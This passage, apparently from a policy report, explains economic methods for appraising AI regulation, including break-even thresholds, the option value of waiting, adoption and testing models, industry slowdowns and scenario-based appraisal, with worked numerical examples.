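Economists regard all three values of η as reasonable, yet one justifies accepting a one in three chance of extinction and another only about one in 40. No data on AI could settle which value is right, because the disagreement is about how much extra money is worth to people who are already rich.

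Medical progress makes a bigger gamble acceptable even when η is high, because people are risking their lives to gain more years of life. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted future years at 1%, they would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for the longer lives alone. But this again ignores future generations, who would never be born if the gamble failed.

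### Benefits lost to caution

A break-even analysis that includes only compliance costs can make a strict rule look cheap. If a measure delays AI or restricts its use, the lost benefits belong on the cost side:

required risk reduction = (compliance cost + benefits forgone) ÷ loss avoided

Suppose the $10 billion measure also delays AI products worth $500 billion a year by one month. The delay costs about $42 billion, so the measure has to lower the risk of a $1 trillion loss by 5.2 percentage points instead of one. If the delayed products include medical treatments that would save 10,000 lives a year, the delay also leads to about 833 deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $8.3 billion to the cost and raises the threshold to six points.

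*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among research on new capabilities, safety research and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

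The extra research removes 24 percentage points in the first case, about a third of the risk, and 11 points in the second, or 44%. In both cases it roughly halves the total hazard that builds up over the period. When the hazard is very high, half of it still leaves many chances for things to go wrong, so the risk falls by a smaller share. An official who tests several starting risks should therefore not assume that the measure removes the same share of each.

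Gan chose the model's starting risks, so these results cannot show that safety research works this well, but officials can compare them with a break-even threshold. If the loss is $1 trillion, cutting the risk by 11 percentage points is worth $110 billion, and the policy more than breaks even if customers lose less than that.

### Who judges the threshold

In a break-even analysis, the official asks readers to judge whether a rule can reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost, instead of estimating how much it will reduce the risk. If the threshold is one percentage point, most readers have no way of knowing whether the rule can achieve it. When the starting risk is 1%, the rule would have to eliminate the risk entirely, even though a one-point reduction sounds modest.

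The official can also change the threshold by picking a different loss. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The $10 billion measure would break even if it lowered the risk of that loss by only three in a million. The same measure can therefore seem to need a large effect or hardly any. An assessment should give both thresholds and say how likely each kind of disaster is, especially since the distribution of losses may have a fat tail.

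Break-even analysis can't determine how much risk is acceptable. A rule may be worth its cost and still leave a risk that most people would reject, or it may reduce the risk to an acceptable level but cost more than the loss it prevents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that Cold War analysts of nuclear systems established the levels of risk that society came to accept, but that governments have not agreed on such levels for AI. It argues that the public should have a say in how much harm to human life is tolerable.

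### When capabilities change

A published threshold goes out of date as AI improves. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a model in which the cost of reproducing a dangerous capability falls after a leading company demonstrates it, so more and more people find it worth acquiring.

Changes in AI capabilities can alter the starting risk and the effectiveness of a rule at once. Suppose a $10 billion measure restricts access to the few models that have a dangerous capability. It removes half of a 2% risk of a $1 trillion loss, so it exactly breaks even. Two years later, cheap copies have tripled the risk to 6%. If the measure still removed half of the risk, it would be worth three times its cost. But if most of the danger comes from copies that it does not cover, it may remove only a tenth of the risk, or 0.6 percentage points, and no longer pay for itself. An official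 who updated only the size of the risk would then wrongly conclude that the measure had become more valuable.

Gibson and Tang, who study regulation at Harvard, include break-even analysis among several methods for appraising AI rules. They argue that governments should keep monitoring AI and be willing to reopen decisions when new information arrives. For a break-even analysis, that means publishing separate figures for the cost of the measure, the loss it is meant to prevent, the starting risk of that loss and the share of that risk the measure removes, because the evidence on each comes from a different source and at a different speed.

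Insurers could help estimate the size of the loss. The US government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If insurers repeated it every year, officials could update the loss in their formula, for example from $1 trillion to $500 billion or $3 trillion. The exercise would help less with estimating the probability, since insurers have no record of AI disasters either.

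Officials can count smaller incidents, but the records are poor. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the Unknown* points out that the main public databases are partly crowdsourced and do not standardise entries consistently. A rise in reports might mean AI is causing more harm or only that more people are reporting it.

Even perfect records would take a long time to show how likely a rare disaster is. If the yearly risk is 1%, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens in ten years, so a decade without a disaster barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. The frequency of incidents the size of CrowdStrike's is easier to estimate. If someone claims that AI causes one every two years on average, five years without any would be strong evidence against the claim.

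Officials can get an answer much sooner by testing the safeguards themselves. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts to misuse a model, and officials assume that it removes the same share of the risk. If the filter costs $10 billion and the loss it guards against is $1 trillion, it breaks even when the risk without it is 1.1%. If testers find that the filter blocks only half the attempts on the next model, the break-even risk rises to 2%. Officials can recalculate this figure as soon as they have the test results.

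## The option value of waiting

A rule can pass a cost-benefit test and still be worth postponing. The usual test compares adopting the rule today with never adopting it, but officials can often adopt it later, when they know more. The option value of waiting is what they gain by postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until then.

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a wild area if it doesn't yet know how much people will come to value it. Society can build more later but can't restore the wilderness, so the expected benefits of building have to exceed the expected costs by some margin. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance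 to find out first whether people want the product.

Both sides of the debate about AI can use this theory. A rule makes companies spend money they can't get back, as building the factory does. Releasing a powerful AI system may do damage that nobody can undo, as building on the wilderness does.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI capability will cause a loss of 100, and a rule costing 20 would prevent all of it. Adopting the rule now yields

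0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

so the rule passes the test. If officials wait, they find out whether the capability is harmful and adopt the rule only if it is. The drawback is that some of the harm arrives before the later rule takes effect. If q is that share of the harm, waiting yields

0.3 × (100 × (1 − q) − 20) = 24 − 30q

If q is zero, waiting is worth 24, more than twice as much as acting now. Waiting saves the cost of the rule in the 70% of cases where the capability turns out to be harmless, an average saving of 14. But society suffers a share q of the expected harm of 30. Waiting is better than acting now only if 30q is less than 14, so q must be below about 47%.

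The limit changes a lot with the other inputs. The rule costs 20 in every row.

| Chance of harm | Loss | Value of acting now | Waiting is best if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | −10 | 80% |
| 30% | 100 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 20% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 280 | 4.7% |

In the top row, the rule fails the ordinary test, but officials should still be ready to adopt it if the harm appears. In the bottom row, the possible loss is so much larger than the cost of the rule that waiting makes sense only if very little of the harm would occur during the wait.

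### Preparing before waiting

If q is 0.6, waiting yields only 6, so officials should act now. But suppose they can cut q to 0.2 by spending 2 on preparation, such as drafting the rule in advance, giving an agency the legal power to impose it, and requiring companies to report incidents. Preparing and then waiting yields 24 − 6 − 2 = 16, which is better than acting now or waiting without preparing. It remains better than acting now as long as preparation costs less than 8.

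*Radical Optionality* recommends roughly this approach for AI. Governments would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the information, legal authority and skill to regulate well if the need becomes clear. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". They meant slowing AI development, not postponing rules, but they also saw a need to prepare. Because the tools for slowing the whole industry do not exist yet, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

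Companies face the same choice when they buy AI. Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, compares full deployment, a small pilot and waiting in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. In this model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment, if a system installed today would gain little from later improvements. A rule written closely around today's models has the same weakness, so faster progress makes it less worth adopting.

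Ordinary impact assessments are bad at measuring the value of preparation. In the example, an official who appraises a reporting duty or a draft rule on its own records a cost of 2 and no benefit. The preparation is worth 10 to a government that will wait anyway, but the official can see this only by including the later decision in the calculation.

### Irreversible rules and irreversible harm

The example assumes that none of the cost of 20 can be recovered once officials adopt the rule. In practice, companies might spend 5 at the start and the other 15 on staff and testing over the following years. If the capability proved harmless and the government repealed the rule in time, they would save the 15. Acting now would then yield 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 20.5. Waiting would be better only if q were below about 12%, so a rule that is easy to repeal is a good substitute for waiting.

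Rules are often hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep a rule that burdens new competitors, and the agency that enforces it has staff and a budget to defend. A review clause, which requires officials to re-examine the rule by a certain date, can help keep repeal possible. If repeal is unlikely whatever the evidence, officials should treat the rule's later costs as sunk too.

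Harm can be just as hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Users also come to depend on AI, which makes it harder to restrict, as in the later stage of the Collingridge dilemma. Some losses, such as deaths, are permanent even if the government bans the system immediately.

Regulators have a reason to postpone a rule if its compliance costs can't be recovered, and a reason to act sooner if the harm it would prevent is irreversible. Pindyck made the same point about climate policy in 2000. Anyone who mentions only one of these reasons can use option value theory to argue for either waiting or acting early.

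Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government might begin with a rule for the few largest developers and extend it to others if smaller models prove dangerous. It might also raise a training-compute threshold that covers too many harmless models, or repeal a rule against a threat that never appeared. An assessment that compares a fixed rule with no rule leaves out the value of these later choices. Gibson and Tang still think policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the harm could be close to existential. This fits the example, in which a larger possible loss weakens the case for waiting.

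### Slower adoption of AI

The best-known formal model is about when to use AI rather than when to regulate it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous.

Each sector of the model economy can use the old technology or the new one. A disaster may or may not be coming. If it comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will be one. The social planner is risk-neutral, so any caution comes from irreversibility and the chance to learn.

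A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

In one illustration, μ is 20% and η is 50%. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average and causes damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60 if the new technology grows by 3.8%.

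A better technology should spread more slowly only when the damage it could do is large. There are two reasons for this. The possible damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay is a relatively small loss, while being stuck with a harmful technology is a large one. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

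The waits of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If learning were ten times faster, so that a disaster would take two years to arrive on average instead of 20, the same formula would give about 11.5 and 13 years, and the two growth rates would lead to nearly the same wait. Part of the wait also comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from adopting it immediately. The model also starts from a world where no sector uses AI, which is no longer possible.

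Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to others. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector, but this would require very detailed information. A simpler policy is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, and say their results support the EU AI Act's approach. But the Act mostly lets companies use AI in high-risk areas if they meet certain requirements, rather than keeping those areas closed until people know more.

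### Learning by using AI

In that model, society learns about the danger by letting time pass. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people have to use AI to discover its harms. The model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely it is that any harm shows up before the regulator decides about the second.

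The table applies the model to an invented case. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and if AI is harmful, it also causes damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and laboratory tests detect a real harm half the time. The figures show the share of full use that the regulator should allow in the first period.

| | 20% chance of harm | 26% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
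| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Learning through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning through use, irreversible | 69% | 47% |
| Laboratory tests, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, the regulator allows AI only if the chance of harm is at most 25%. If people learn through use and can stop using AI later, the regulator should allow full use up to a chance of about 39%, accepting a likely loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. (The limit printed in the paper would be 61%, but that seems to be a sign error, because the payoffs it describes give 39%.)

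If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, an optimistic regulator becomes more careful, while a slightly pessimistic one allows some use to learn from it. Laboratory tests let regulators learn about AI without exposing anyone to it, and if adoption is also irreversible, even the optimistic regulator should wait for the results.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in the real world, such as drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test might show that a chatbot makes it easier to cheat on essays, but not what schools will look like after teachers and students adjust to it.

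This suggests handling different AI risks differently. A government can reasonably learn about chatbots in schools by letting some schools use them, as long as the schools can stop. But to learn whether a model helps people make a pathogen, it needs tests before release, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

Preparing for harm, such as by improving cyber security, makes early use of AI less dangerous, but it also makes learning about the danger less valuable. Gans therefore finds that limiting harm and speeding up adoption are partly substitutes when people learn through use.

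### Testing, liability and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a developer who can release an AI system to everyone, or test it on a limited group before deciding whether to release it widely. A larger test is more likely to be informative but exposes more people to harm, so someone has to decide how much to learn this way.

They find that making developers pay for harm isn't enough if developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would earn 20 and might cause harm of 100. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30% expects harm of 30, which exceeds the gain of 20, and would not allow the release. A developer who puts the chance at 5% expects to pay only 5 and releases the system. If the law also caps liability below the full harm, the developer expects to pay even less.

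A tax based on the regulator's own estimate can stop a harmful general release, but optimistic developers would still test on too many people because they expect the test to lead to a profitable product. The regulator could correct the tax for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

A two-stage rule works in the model. The regulator either approves the system at once or requires a test of a certain size, then uses the results to approve it or have it withdrawn. The regulator doesn't intervene for systems whose effects are fairly certain.

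An earlier version of the research concluded instead that a combination of testing and limited liability would work best, as Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) reported. The change shows how sensitive such advice is to the details of a model.

The 2025 result also depends on being able to reverse a release. According to Kellogg Insight, withdrawing the technology behind ChatGPT would be all but impossible because so many other applications already use it. The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes. If the developer's estimate of 5% is closer to the truth, the regulator will block useful products and count those decisions as successes.

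### The case for holding off

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option theory to argue against passing AI bills early. Legislators who wait keep the right to act later, when they can see where the problems are. In the meantime, AI is already regulated to some extent. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection law, product recalls and many court cases on discrimination by algorithms.

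This argument works well for harms that existing law already covers. If a court can punish a lender for discriminating with AI, relatively little of the harm goes unchecked while legislators wait, so q is low. Rinehart also acknowledges that waiting has a downside for business. While the government holds its option, a company that may have to comply faces uncertainty. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

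Rinehart argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. But like Broughel's early warning signs, detection helps only if governments can still act in time. Tewari cites a warning from management research that a later decision counts as an option only if there is a credible right to take it and the loss in the meantime is limited. Congress has the right to pass an AI law later, but it may not be willing to, and the loss in the meantime may not be limited.

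In 2010, the legal scholar John McGinnis made a different case against early controls. He argued that governments should support research on safe AI instead of banning or heavily regulating advanced AI, partly because they could not verify that other countries were obeying a ban. In the worked example, such research is closer to the preparatory step than to simply waiting.

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a shorter argument in October 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). He thinks AI can stay lightly regulated for now because much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive, and overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". EconoTimes notes that he offered no data and did not say who would be worse off from a delay.

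If Cowen is right that rules grow, the example does favour waiting. Suppose every rule ends up costing 40 instead of 20. Acting now then yields −10, while waiting yields 18 − 30q, which is positive if q is below 60%. But this reasoning works only for harms that society can tolerate for a while, because even excessive regulation later would not make up for an early disaster.

### How much time a slowdown buys

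The argument against waiting is that AI may be moving too fast for a later rule to arrive in time. Governments could respond by acting sooner, or AI companies could slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In the example, a slowdown reduces q without requiring governments to act faster.

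In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so the delay may give everyone little extra time to prepare. The estimated effect is probably so much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't agreed to stop.

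Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single waiting period, presumably because the delays add up over several models. It is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

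These results can't be compared directly with the two to three days, because they concern a different policy and a different milestone. Both depend on forecasts of how AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has been able to check. Even 126 days is only about a tenth of the time between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. A government would gain very little from the extra time if it only then started drafting a law, but it could gain a lot if it already had a rule and an agency ready.

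Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years and that the United States is not that far ahead of China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose its benefits. If the lost benefits are 5 in the example, a delay has to reduce q by at least 17 percentage points to be worthwhile.

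### What the theory leaves out

Option theory explains why q matters but can't determine its value, which depends on how fast the harm arrives and how fast the government acts.

Suppose officials start drafting a rule as soon as they get a clear warning of a disaster that could then happen at any time. Then q is the chance that the disaster happens before the rule applies. The AI Act's main high-risk rules will take 79 months from proposal to application, while an agency that already has a draft and the power to impose it might need 12.

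| Time until the rule applies | Disaster comes 20 years after the warning, on average | 2 years after the warning, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 79 months | q = 28% | q = 96% |
| 12 months | q = 5% | q = 39% |

With the 47% limit from the original example, waiting is worse than acting now only when the government is slow and the disaster is fast. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to 4.7%, and acting now is better in all four cases. Governments can sometimes move much faster than in these cases, as when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, but such orders do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

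The rate of learning is just as uncertain. In the example, officials who wait always find out whether the capability is harmful, but in practice they might learn nothing and have to decide on the original odds. If q is 0.2, adopting the rule late would then yield 0.3 × 80 − 20 = 4. Waiting is therefore better than acting now only if the chance of finding out is above 43%, or 57% if officials first had to spend 2 on preparation to get q that low.

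With the numbers Acemoglu and Lensman chose, a decade without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming only from 20% to 13%. An official who expects to know much more about AI risks by 2030 should be able to say which test, incident or experiment will provide the information, and which result would be enough to justify adopting the rule.

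## Scenario-based appraisal

Most of the numbers in an appraisal, including the value of waiting, depend on how fast AI improves. Officials usually assume one rate of progress and build it into the baseline. In a scenario-based appraisal, they work out what each policy would cost in several futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in all of them. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model.

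In this invented example, AI capabilities might grow slowly, steadily or fast. Each figure is the total cost to society, counting compliance and any harm the policy fails to prevent.

| | Slow growth | Steady growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Fixed rule | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Staged rule | 5 | 18 | 40 |

The fixed rule costs 15 under slow or steady growth, because companies do the same compliance work in both cases. Under fast growth it costs 60, because much of the harm comes from systems that its drafters did not foresee. Sytsma likewise finds that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when the policy does not change. The staged rule starts with light duties and adds stricter ones if capabilities pass a set level. Under steady growth it costs slightly more than the fixed rule because the stricter duties arrive later.

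An official who considers only steady growth will recommend the fixed rule. If slow growth is the only alternative, that rule has the lowest expected cost only when steady growth is at least 77% likely. The threshold rises to 87% if the only alternative is fast growth.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such problems, now called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It has four main steps:

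1. List the possible policies and the inputs that nobody can pin down, such as the number of AI systems or the share of harm a rule would prevent.
2. Give each input a wide range and calculate how every policy performs in hundreds or thousands of combinations.
3. Find the combinations in which each policy fails, for example by costing far more than the best alternative, and work out what they have in common.
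4. Revise the policies to fix those weaknesses and run the calculation again.

Decision makers then see which failures remain and judge whether they are likely enough to worry about. In the example, the third step would show that the fixed rule fails under fast growth. Officials might then turn it into the staged rule, which lowers the cost in that future from 60 to 40.

A sensitivity test is much narrower, because the official already has a preferred policy and usually changes one input at a time. Suppose each system covered by a rule would do €20,000 of harm a year, the rule prevents half of it, and compliance costs €6,000.

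| Change | Net benefit per system |
|---|---|
| None | €4,000 |
| Harm 30% lower | €1,000 |
| Share of harm prevented 30% lower | €1,000 |
| Compliance cost 30% higher | €2,200 |
| All three changes | −€2,900 |

The rule passes when any one input changes but fails when all three change together. This could easily happen with AI, because a new generation of models might make fewer mistakes, fail in ways that the required tests miss, and force companies to redo their paperwork. With four inputs and five values for each, changing one at a time takes 17 calculations and trying every combination takes 625. A computer can do either almost instantly, so the difficulty is in choosing the ranges of values.

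### Regret and expected cost

Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a scenario and the best result available in that scenario. The lowest costs in the first table are 0 under slow growth, 15 under steady growth and 40 under fast growth. Subtracting them gives the regrets:

| | Slow growth | Steady growth | Fast growth | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
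| Fixed rule | 15 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged rule | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, in this case the staged rule. Maximin would also pick the staged rule, because its highest cost, 40, is lower than that of either alternative. Unlike maximin, minimax regret also penalizes spending 15 on a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

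Neither criterion uses probabilities. Suppose officials think that slow growth has a probability of 80%, steady growth 15% and fast growth 5%. The expected costs are:

- No rule: 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 8
- Fixed rule: 0.80 × 15 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.05 × 60 = 17.25
- Staged rule: 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 18 + 0.05 × 40 = 8.7

Expected value therefore favours having no rule, while minimax regret favours the staged rule.

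The choice between expected cost and minimax regret should depend mostly on how far officials trust the probabilities. If the probability of steady growth stays at 15%, the staged rule has the lower expected cost once the probability of fast growth exceeds about 6.1%. Nobody can tell a 5% chance of fast AI progress from a 6.1% chance, so the expected costs give very little reason to prefer no rule. But if officials had good evidence that fast growth had only a 1% chance and slow growth an 84% chance, having no rule would cost 4 on average and the staged rule 7.3. Officials using minimax regret would still choose the staged rule, because the method does not take probabilities into account.

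The choice also depends on the size of the stakes. Like insurance, the staged rule raises the expected cost, here by 0.7, but lowers the maximum regret, from 60 to 5. If one unit is €1 million, a government can easily absorb a loss of 100, and gains and losses will roughly even out over many such decisions, so it should mostly go by expected cost. If one unit is 0.1% of national output, a loss of 100 is a tenth of the economy, and the lower maximum regret seems well worth the extra expected cost.

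Officials should also check the costs in the table. The staged rule costs 40 under fast growth only if the stricter duties take effect in time, and after the AI Act's delays, officials can't assume they will. If delay raised that cost above 75, the fixed rule would have the smaller maximum regret.

### What official guidance requires

The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023) states in its foresight chapter (Tool #20) that impact assessments "should" take account of megatrends, which are global trends likely to last for decades. The Commission lists 14, including urbanisation, migration and accelerating technological change. Using scenarios is optional. Officials who use them identify the relevant ones, consider how they would affect the problem and the policy's objectives, and design options that could work under them.

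The tool suggests using scenarios to stress-test policies, but none of its three steps requires officials to calculate what each option would cost in each future. It warns that designing scenarios takes a lot of time and resources, and recommends existing ones to officials who haven't planned ahead. It also suggests a half-day workshop on megatrends with four to eight colleagues. The workshop could alert officials that AI may improve quickly, but it would not determine which policy they should choose in that case.

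The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which covers regulations as well as spending, says that officials "must" consider risk and uncertainty. They should run sensitivity tests and calculate switching values, which are break-even thresholds like the 6.1% chance of fast growth. The guidance lists scenario analysis under "advanced methods" and says a few what-if questions may be enough for cheap, low-risk proposals. It also covers tail risks such as pandemics, which ordinary confidence intervals often fail to capture. Real options analysis, a way of valuing flexibility, comes with a warning that it can look more precise than it is because someone usually has to supply the probabilities.

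None of the European, British or Californian assessments of AI rules used scenarios for what AI could do. California's came closest, with three scenarios for how many businesses the rules would cover. But the economists averaged these into a single headline figure, which hides the differences that a scenario analysis is supposed to show.

The Commission had already assessed the AI Act when it added foresight to its guidelines later in 2021, and it did no assessment of the 2025 omnibus. Even with the new guidance, many of its assessments would lack the numbers for a table of costs, and officials who can't quantify the harm a rule prevents in one future can't do so for several. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024 for the European Parliament in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, and found that only 42% fully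 quantified costs and 26% fully quantified benefits.

### Existing scenarios for AI

Governments already have scenarios that fit the example quite well. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (July 2026) describes five futures, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. They also differ in how controllable AI is, how widely people use it, how it affects jobs and how far countries cooperate. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the futures range from less disruption than expected to strong economic growth with widespread job losses and severe risks.

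The Government Office for Science developed an earlier set of scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published it in 2025. The office presented them as a way to find policies that can withstand a range of conditions, and said in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that they were not predictions. It now says that AI capabilities, investment and adoption have increased significantly since 2023. The scenarios therefore needed replacing well before 2030, even though they were meant to help policymakers cope with change.

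The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) considers four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and finds all four plausible. In the lowest scenario, AI's capabilities stay roughly where they were when the OECD wrote the paper. Even this scenario can go out of date quickly. An official who had based it on AI's October 2025 score on freelance projects would already have to raise it.

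RAND researcher Jackson uses four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe. All assume that advanced AI brings large benefits and differ only in the type and cost of the incidents it causes. The futures are useful for testing plans to limit damage, but they can't show whether a rule would still be worthwhile if AI progress stalled and the benefits were small. An official could combine them with the British office's three rates of progress to get 12 futures, but comparing three policies would then require 36 results. Someone would still have to estimate the number of systems, the compliance costs and the harms from the descriptions.

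*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes one possible path in great detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future can be useful even if it is unlikely. A story like this can reveal a gap in a law, such as an emergency power that nobody has. It is much less suitable as a column in a table of expected costs, because the probability that events follow the whole story is close to zero.

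### Where the probabilities come from

To calculate expected costs, officials need a probability for each scenario. With no past cases to count, they usually have to ask experts. One way to do this is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

RAND's study of 24 US experts used this method, but it can't supply the probabilities, because the experts rated the desirability and feasibility of policies, not the speed of AI progress. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. RAND published these answers in March 2026, more than a year after collecting them. Three months later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. This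 shows that judgements about what governments will do can go out of date as quickly as judgements about AI, though it doesn't prove the experts wrong, since they may have thought such restrictions feasible but undesirable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a larger Delphi study, in which 272 experts assessed harm directly in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories.

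These answers are hard to combine into an overall probability. If each of the 18 risks had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. The answers also assume current trajectories, but the table needs estimates of how much lower the risk would be under slow growth and how much higher under fast growth.

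Forecasts of AI capabilities are closer to what officials need. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts regularly, so outsiders can see how they have changed. After *AI 2027* came out, its authors pushed their forecast for autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said the forecasts had hardly changed and that the authors felt "somewhat more confident".

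Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the most aggressive forecaster among them had given this a 50% chance before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

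Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of reaching at least that factor by November was under 4%.

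Officials have little reason to trust the next forecast to within a few percentage points, because the forecasters could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. One surprise doesn't make them bad forecasters, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. METR's estimate is also rough. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2.

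Suppose an official in August had defined fast growth in the table as a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, and had used the most aggressive forecast. With probabilities of 4% for fast growth and 15% for steady growth, the expected cost is 7 with no rule and about 8.4 with the staged rule, so the official would have chosen no rule. If METR's central estimate is right, growth then turned out to be fast, and having no rule would have cost 100, compared with 40 under the staged rule. This example is chosen with hindsight, and if growth had been slow, the staged rule would have cost 5 and achieved nothing. But it shows that the choice can depend on a probability that forecasters have trouble estimating even three months ahead.

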